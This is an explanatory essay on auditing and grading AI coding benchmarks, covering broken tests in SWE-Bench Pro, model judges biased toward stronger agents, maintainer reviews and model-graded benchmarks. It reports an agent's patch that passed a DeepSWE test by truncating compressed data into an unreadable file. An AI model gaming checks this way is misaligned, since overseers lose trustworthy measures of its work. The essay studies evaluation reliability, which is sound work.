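Benchmark auditors also use models to pick out cases that deserve a closer look. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended in February as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter used the task descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken.

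OpenAI then reviewed the 286 tasks in two ways. In one review, investigator agents ran tests and inspected each project's code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers formed a view of each task from its description, tests and reference solution before they saw the models' analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

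The engineers confirmed most of what the models had flagged and judged the tasks more harshly than the agents did. They chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both totals leave out any broken tasks among them.

Models can pass some of the tasks that the engineers considered broken. The engineers put 249 tasks in this group, which leaves 482 others. The best model passed 80.3% of the benchmark, or about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249. Some of the 249 have tests that accept incomplete work. After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

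Datacurve, a company that builds training data for coding models, had audited SWE-Bench Pro earlier in the year while introducing a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on every task, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat reported that SWE-Bench Pro's tests had accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24%. Datacurve's own page lists these rates as 8% and 25%.

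The 8.5% and 24% are evidently shares of all the attempts that Datacurve reviewed, although VentureBeat's wording suggests that they are the tests' false acceptance and false rejection rates. If the tests had erred on 8.5% of the wrong patches and 24% of the correct ones, their overall error rate would have to lie between those two numbers. But VentureBeat also reports that the tests gave the wrong verdict on about a third of all attempts, which is roughly the sum of the two figures.

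If half of the attempts had passed the tests, for example, 17% of the passes and 48% of the failures would have been wrong by the judge's standard. The tests would have rejected about 37% of the correct patches, not 24%.

Even then, the figures measure how often the tests and one model judge disagreed. According to the notes published with Shi (2026), *DeepSWE*, a talk by one of Datacurve's engineers, the company's later technical report presents the result as disagreement, not as a true error rate. Some of the 24% could be wrong patches that the judge should not have approved. Datacurve also had an interest in the outcome. By the same method, its own benchmark's tests had a false acceptance share of 0.3% and a false rejection share of 1.1%.

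### Requiring a test for every objection

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited both benchmarks with a stricter rule that an objection to a passing patch counts only if it comes with a failing test. An agent lists the requirements in the task description, looks for one that the patch may violate, and writes a test for it. The patch must fail the test and the reference solution must pass it. A second agent then decides, from the description alone, whether the task requires the tested behaviour.

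The audit rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4%) across five benchmarks, including 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE. The Verified figure is lower than the 15% to 20% that Yu, Cao and colleagues found with their strengthened test suites. Yao and colleagues exclude tests that only the reference solution justifies, which may explain the difference, but the patches also came from different agents.

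The result for DeepSWE is hard to reconcile with Datacurve's. Yao and colleagues found that 20% of all DeepSWE attempts, including those that had failed the tests, were false passes, while Datacurve found 0.3% with its judge. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 15% and 8.5%. The two audits used different samples of attempts, but that can hardly explain the whole gap on DeepSWE. A model that reads a long patch once can easily miss an unhandled case, and an agent that writes and runs tests has a better chance of finding it.

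In one DeepSWE example, the official tests checked that one compressed snapshot was smaller than another. An agent's patch guaranteed this by cutting bytes off the end of the compressed data, which left a file that no program could decompress. The patch is clearly wrong, and a test that tries to decompress the file fails on it.

The description of another DeepSWE task, which involves writing output to a file, doesn't specify whether file names containing a colon must work. The reference solution handles them, but many of the agents' patches do not. Yao and colleagues recorded this as a flaw in the description and did not count it against the patches.

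Models decided what the specification required, which is still a matter of judgement. A smaller version of the audit gives some idea of how uncertain those decisions were. It examined only a sample of the attempts at each task, then ran the resulting tests on all the others. On three benchmarks, it rejected 1,863 attempts, but the full audit had rejected only 49% of these.

If a test checks something the task requires, every patch that fails it is wrong, even if someone wrote the test in response to a different patch. So either the full audit missed hundreds of wrong patches, or many of the shared tests check behaviour that the descriptions don't specify. Yao and colleagues mostly favour the second explanation. If that is right, some of the 34.4% may also depend on such tests.

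A failed test needs the same scrutiny when the judges approve the program. Farrag describes an MBPP task in which the program must find the smallest n for which n! is a multiple of a given number. The task's example gives 4 as the answer for 5, but 4! is 24, which is not a multiple of 5. A program that follows the task description returns 5 and fails the example. The judges' approval is a reason to check the test, but the arithmetic is the evidence that the test is wrong.

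The calculation at the start shows why a confirmed failing input deserves much more weight than an unexplained objection. A correct program never fails a valid test, so it can now be rejected only if someone misread the specification or the output. If that happens for 1% of correct programs and the other figures stay the same, a program with a confirmed failing input and the panel's approval has a 7% chance of being correct, compared with 43% before anyone checked the failure.

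## What this means for grading programming benchmarks

A benchmark combines hundreds of verdicts into a score, and people use the scores to compare models. If the tests wrongly reject a tenth of every model's correct programs, the ranking stays the same. Wrong verdicts do more harm to the comparison when they affect one model more than another.

Leading models now score so close together that this can decide a ranking. The top score on SWE-bench Verified reached 97.00% by 1 September 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve model-written code. The top system therefore failed only 15 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's audit had found serious flaws in 82 tasks, so that system must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones.

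### Smaller differences and reversed ones

J is the share of correct programs a judge accepts minus the share of incorrect programs it accepts. A judge that accepts 90% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has a J of 0.

If 60% of a model's programs are correct, this judge accepts 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62% of them. If a new version of the model gets 62% right, the judge accepts 63.4%, so a true gain of 2 points looks like a gain of 1.4. As long as its error rates stay constant, the judge multiplies every true difference between models by J, which is 0.7 here. Apart from chance variation, the models keep the same ranking, but small gains become harder to detect.

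Now suppose the new version writes in an unusual style, and the judge accepts only 85.2% of its correct programs. It then accepts 60.4% of the programs overall, and the new version appears to be 1.6 points worse than the old one. Li gives the general formula:

judged difference = d + J × true difference.

J is the old version's, and d is the effect of the changed error rates on the new version's score. If a share p of the new version's programs are correct, then

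d = (change in acceptance of correct programs) × p + (change in acceptance of incorrect programs) × (1 − p).

In the example, d is −4.8 × 0.62, or about −3 points. Adding 0.7 × 2 gives −1.6. A judge is most likely to pick the wrong winner when two versions are close, because the second term of the formula shrinks with the gap between them but d may not.

Measuring the judge's error rates and correcting for them, as the Singapore study did for feedback on student programs, makes the comparison in this example less accurate. Correcting with the old version's error rates means subtracting 20 from the new version's 60.4% and dividing by 0.7, which gives an estimate of 57.7%. The true figure is 62%, so the estimate is 4.3 points too low, while the uncorrected comparison was off by only 3.6 points. The correction removes the shrinkage, but it also divides d by J, which increases the size of d from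 −3 to about −4.3 points. If d were zero, the correction would be exact.

A high J over a whole benchmark can also mislead when comparing two versions of a model, because they usually solve mostly the same tasks and the true difference comes entirely from the tasks that only one solves. A judge with constant error rates on each task therefore shrinks the difference according to its J on those tasks. On web-browsing tasks that Li also analysed, the judges' J was 0.55 where two agents' results differed and 0.67 where they matched.

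### Twenty pairs of coding agents

Li measured these effects on SWE-bench Verified. All 35 submissions used mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets different models work on a task. For 250 of the tasks, three model judges read the issue and the patch and decided whether the patch resolved the issue, without running code or seeing the tests. An outage stopped a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, partway through, so Li analysed its verdicts separately.

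Before collecting any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of versions to compare, most of them a model and its successor, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Li counted a patch as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests, so the tests' mistakes affect every error rate in the table. The last two columns give the average error, in percentage points, in the difference between two versions.

| Judge | Median false acceptance | Median false rejection | Error in the difference | Error after correction |
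|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 10% | 3.3 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 13% | 2.9 | 21.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 22% | 5.1 | 16.5 |

On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than failed patches from the weaker half. They also accepted more of the stronger agents' successful patches, but this difference was smaller, so J was lower for the stronger agents. Li found the same pattern on these tasks in eight submissions that used a different agent system, OpenHands.

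GPT-5.5's review of the sampled patches is some evidence against unfair tests being the explanation. It disagreed with the tests on 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted, and this share was no higher for stronger agents. However, GPT-5.5 may have the same blind spots as the judges.

The judges ranked the 35 agents in roughly the same order as the tests did, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. They were less reliable when comparing agents with similar test scores. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was moved to a new set-up with more reasoning effort, its test score fell by 0.4 points, but its score rose by 8.0 points with GPT-5 mini as the judge and by 9.6 with GPT-6 Sol.

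Across 60 comparisons (three judges on 20 pairs), the judges overstated the newer version's improvement by an average of 2.8 points. Changes in error rates added 6.8 points in the newer version's favour on average, while shrinkage removed about 4. A majority vote of the three judges did no better than the judges alone, as expected if they were all biased toward the stronger agents.

When Li corrected each new version's score with the old version's error rates, the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and the error grew in 59 of the 60 comparisons. The correction removed the shrinkage, which had been offsetting part of d, and then divided d by J. The median J on these pairs was between 0.19 and 0.38, depending on the judge, so the division multiplied d by 2.6 to 5.3.

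Some of the increase in error came from noise, which the division also magnifies. Errors also grew after the correction for simulated judges with constant error rates, but by a factor of 1.7, compared with a factor of 5.2 for the real judges. Claude Opus 5.5's error grew much less on the patches it had managed to judge, from 3.5 points to 5.2 points.

In eight of the 60 comparisons, a judge reported a clear improvement where the tests showed no clear difference between the two versions. No judge confidently preferred a version that did clearly worse on the tests, but a judge did so on τ-bench, another benchmark Li examined, in which agents handle customer-service requests. On its retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 71% of the time and GPT-4o 62%, as measured by the final state of the shop's database, but GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude.

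This is partly because the shop's policy says an agent should not use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. All of Claude's conversations broke this rule, while fewer than half of GPT-4o's successful ones did. The database check did not test for this, but GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. GPT-6 Sol may have applied the policy correctly, but it measured something different from the database check, and Claude's habit of breaking the rule turned that difference into a large d.

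### What maintainers would accept

Test results and the decisions of software maintainers can differ for the same reason. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of this in March 2026. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. All but 31 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes, and METR did not tell them which patches came from a model.

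Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 patches that human developers had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a model with a merge rate of 34% would score 50%. The merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score after this adjustment, and 35 points below it before.

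Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks, and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The adjustment assumes that maintainers would reject good patches from models as often as they rejected good patches from people. The human patches had gone through review and revision before being merged, whereas each model had a single attempt. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

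The 24 points are not a false acceptance rate for the tests, because the main reason maintainers gave for some rejections was code quality. For instance, the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. SWE-bench's tests don't measure that, and a patch can meet its specification in a style the maintainers dislike. For other rejections, the main reason was that the patch did not fix the issue or broke other code. If the maintainers were right in those cases, the tests had accepted incorrect programs.

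The balance between these reasons varied by model. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers would merge barely rose, but many more attempts passed the tests and failed only on quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than Anthropic's models. Rankings by test results and by maintainers' decisions could therefore differ even if both were free of mistakes.

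The gap doesn't seem to come only from fussiness about finishing touches. METR also asked how far each patch had got toward being mergeable and counted anything above 80% as a success. The gap was about as large by that measure.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 tasks. Only one task had tests that rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit found unfair tests far more often, but it covered only tasks that a strong model kept failing.

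### Benchmarks with model graders

Code quality is one of the main reasons benchmark makers use a model as a grader. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) includes 70 refactoring tasks, in which an agent has to reorganise code without changing what it does. Every model tested would have passed 60% to 80% of these tasks on the tests alone, but the pass rate on quality was 15 to 40 points lower. Claude Opus 4.5 graded quality by checking each patch against yes-or-no criteria written by engineers, such as whether the agent had deleted the old copies of a function it had moved.

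Several other benchmarks also use model graders. *DevBench* (2026) uses a model to rate the relevance and helpfulness of short code completions. *ProjDevBench* (2026) uses one to review whole projects for quality and for violations of the stated requirements. *JoyFrontBench* (2026) and *EvoWeb* (2026) use models to grade web applications. All four compared the model's grades with people's. Kappa, in the table, measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

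| Benchmark | What people also graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | 200 gradings of criteria | Kappa 0.88 |
| *ProjDevBench* | Whether submissions broke a requirement | Same verdict 85% of the time, kappa 0.71 |
| *JoyFrontBench* | 726 criteria on 30 problems | Same verdict 83% of the time, kappa 0.65 |
| *DevBench* | 450 completions | Rank correlation 0.81, large disagreements on 11% |
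| *EvoWeb* | 300 runs of a test in a browser | Average grade equal on functional tests, 5 points too high on integration tests |

Most of these figures give the size of the disagreement but not its direction. If a grader is too lenient as often as it is too strict, the errors partly cancel in the score. *EvoWeb* does show a direction on integration tests, which normally check that features work together. Its grader was more lenient than people, with an average score of 0.770 compared with their 0.720. A model that does well on single features but badly at combining them would gain from that leniency. The overall agreement rate doesn't show whether any particular model did.

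Small error rates on single criteria can add up to a large error rate on tasks. In *SWE Atlas*, questions about a codebase have 10.5 criteria on average, and an answer has to meet all of them. If a grader recognises 97% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent, a perfect answer to a question with ten criteria passes with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. Errors probably cluster within answers, which would make the loss smaller. But an agreement rate for criteria is still a poor guide to the benchmark's published pass rate.

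*JoyFrontBench* lets an answer miss some of its criteria, but with a pass mark of 80%, most of its core tasks (86.6%) have so few criteria that an answer must meet every one. Raising the pass mark from 75% to 90% lowered the average success rate from 58% to 45%, so the choice of pass mark affects scores considerably even when every grade is right.

Li's results also make it important to know which models' answers people graded. In *SWE Atlas*, the 200 human gradings covered answers by only GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.5 is also the grader. The benchmark ranks newer models, led by GPT-5.4 at 43.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 41.9%, each with a margin of error of about 3.3 points. If the grader were slightly more lenient toward one of them, that could account for the whole difference.

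Raghavendra and colleagues also had the grader repeat 510 of its gradings five times, and it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them. This shows that the grader is consistent, but it could still be repeating the same mistakes.

Other benchmarks drew their samples more widely. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) compared its graders with people on 1,401 steps in 18 web applications, six built by each of three models. *DevBench* included work by every model it compared in its 450 completions, and its grader came from a company that had made none of those models. This choice of grader removes the most obvious reason for favouritism, although models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes.

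Two other ways of checking a grader give weaker evidence. *Trace2Eval* (2026) revised its grader's instructions over several rounds until the scores came closer to a fixed set of human scores. This can fit the instructions to those examples, so the final agreement should be measured on examples not used in the revisions. *Beyond Passing Tests* used another benchmark's official model grader and had a second model rescore a third of the submissions. The rank correlation was 0.86, but two models can agree because they share a bias.

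*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Tests check behaviour wherever possible, and a model grades qualities such as readability. Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

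To find weak criteria, each task's author tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or lazy solution. The author then wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference, to see whether the criteria rejected it, and four more solutions of varying quality, to see whether the scores separated them. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer misclassifications than on other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere in the same announcement the 81% refers only to false acceptances, and the comparison is only with SWE-Bench Pro. They don't report how often the grading model and a maintainer agree on a criterion.

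FrontierCode also uses a model to deal with hidden names. When a correct patch differs from the reference in a function name or the wording of an error, the model edits the tests or the patched program so that they fit together, and the tests then run as usual. A patch that called its function `read_hint` instead of `get_annotation` could then pass. The model might also remove a requirement from the tests or repair a bug in the program, so somebody should review a sample of the edits.

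One FrontierCode task shows how far its scores are from a measure of correctness. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints warnings, and use it for every warning in a C++ project. Some warnings have several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through `LOG_WARNING` and printed the rest directly, as in this simplified version:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line of the message\n";
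std::cerr << "Second line of the message\n";
```

The output is the same as if every line had gone through `LOG_WARNING`. But if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` prints, the lines of a warning would end up in different places. A blocker rejects this style, so the patch scores zero. A maintainer may well want that rule, but a reader who took the score as the rate of working code would underrate the model. The rule also affects the ranking, because one model regularly wrote code this way.

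Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than the first version. Claude Opus 5.5 has the best score, 45.5%. SWE-2 ranked third among eight models on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0, though its drop may reflect the changed tasks as well as the changed criteria.

A benchmark can avoid the biases of a model grader by scoring patches only with hand-written programs that check what each patch does. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE scores its 113 tasks this way. The programs treat every model's patches alike, but they don't measure code quality, and an audit by Yao and colleagues found many incomplete patches among those the programs accepted.

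### A grading procedure

Tests should decide whether a program works, and test writers should base them on the specification. Each expected result should follow from a sentence in the task description or a calculation that anyone can repeat. This keeps the tests from requiring names like `get_annotation` and other details specific to the reference solution. Test writers should also check the reference solution. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, it differs from the patch that the project accepted, and Cognition says that its reviews often found subtle errors in the original patches. Before using a test suite, test writers can also try to write a wrong program that passes and a correct one that fails, as FrontierCode does.

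Model judges should then read the programs and flag those on which they disagree with the tests. In Li's study, GPT-5.5 disputed the test result for 23% of the programs that failed the tests but were accepted by most judges, and for 49% of those that passed but were rejected by most judges. Where the judges all agreed with the tests, it disputed only 3% of the results. If GPT-5.5 was mostly right, a reviewer who starts with the disagreements will find a faulty test many times faster than one who picks programs at random.

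The judges' verdicts should not change the score directly, because the judges' biases would then affect the ranking. If a reviewer finds a faulty test while checking a flagged program, the benchmark's makers should repair the test and rerun it on every system. Overturning only the test results that a judge questioned would help whichever systems the judges tend to favour.

Reviewers also need to examine a random sample of programs from every system in the comparison, because the flagged cases leave out mistakes that the tests and the judges share. Suppose the tests pass 70% of a system's 500 patches. Reviewers examine 100 of those patches at random and overturn nine passes and three failures. The tests overstated the score in the sample by 6 points, so the best estimate for the system is 64%, give or take about 6 points. This method works even if the tests' error rates differ between systems,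 because each system's correction comes from its own patches.

The sample should use the same tasks for every system, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for a difference in ability. Li suggests 40 tasks as a rough minimum, but close comparisons need far more. If two versions are 5 points apart on a benchmark of 500 tasks, and their results differ on a quarter of the tasks, reviewers would have to examine both versions' programs on 305 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Li calculates that also using a model judge's verdicts would reduce this to 276 at best. Few benchmark makers can review that many, and those who can't should report such systems as tied.

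Human reviewers also need rules, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. Reviewers should not know which system wrote a program. When they call a program incorrect, they should give an input on which it breaks the specification, so that others can check it. They should record complaints about quality separately, and the benchmark should publish these as a separate score, because readers can't tell from a combined score whether a model writes incorrect code or correct code of poor quality.

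The benchmark's makers should publish, along with the scores, the false acceptance and false rejection rates that reviewers found for each system and the number of programs they checked. Readers can then see whether a two-point lead could come from a difference in error rates. Each new system needs its own sample, because the error rates for older systems may not apply to it.
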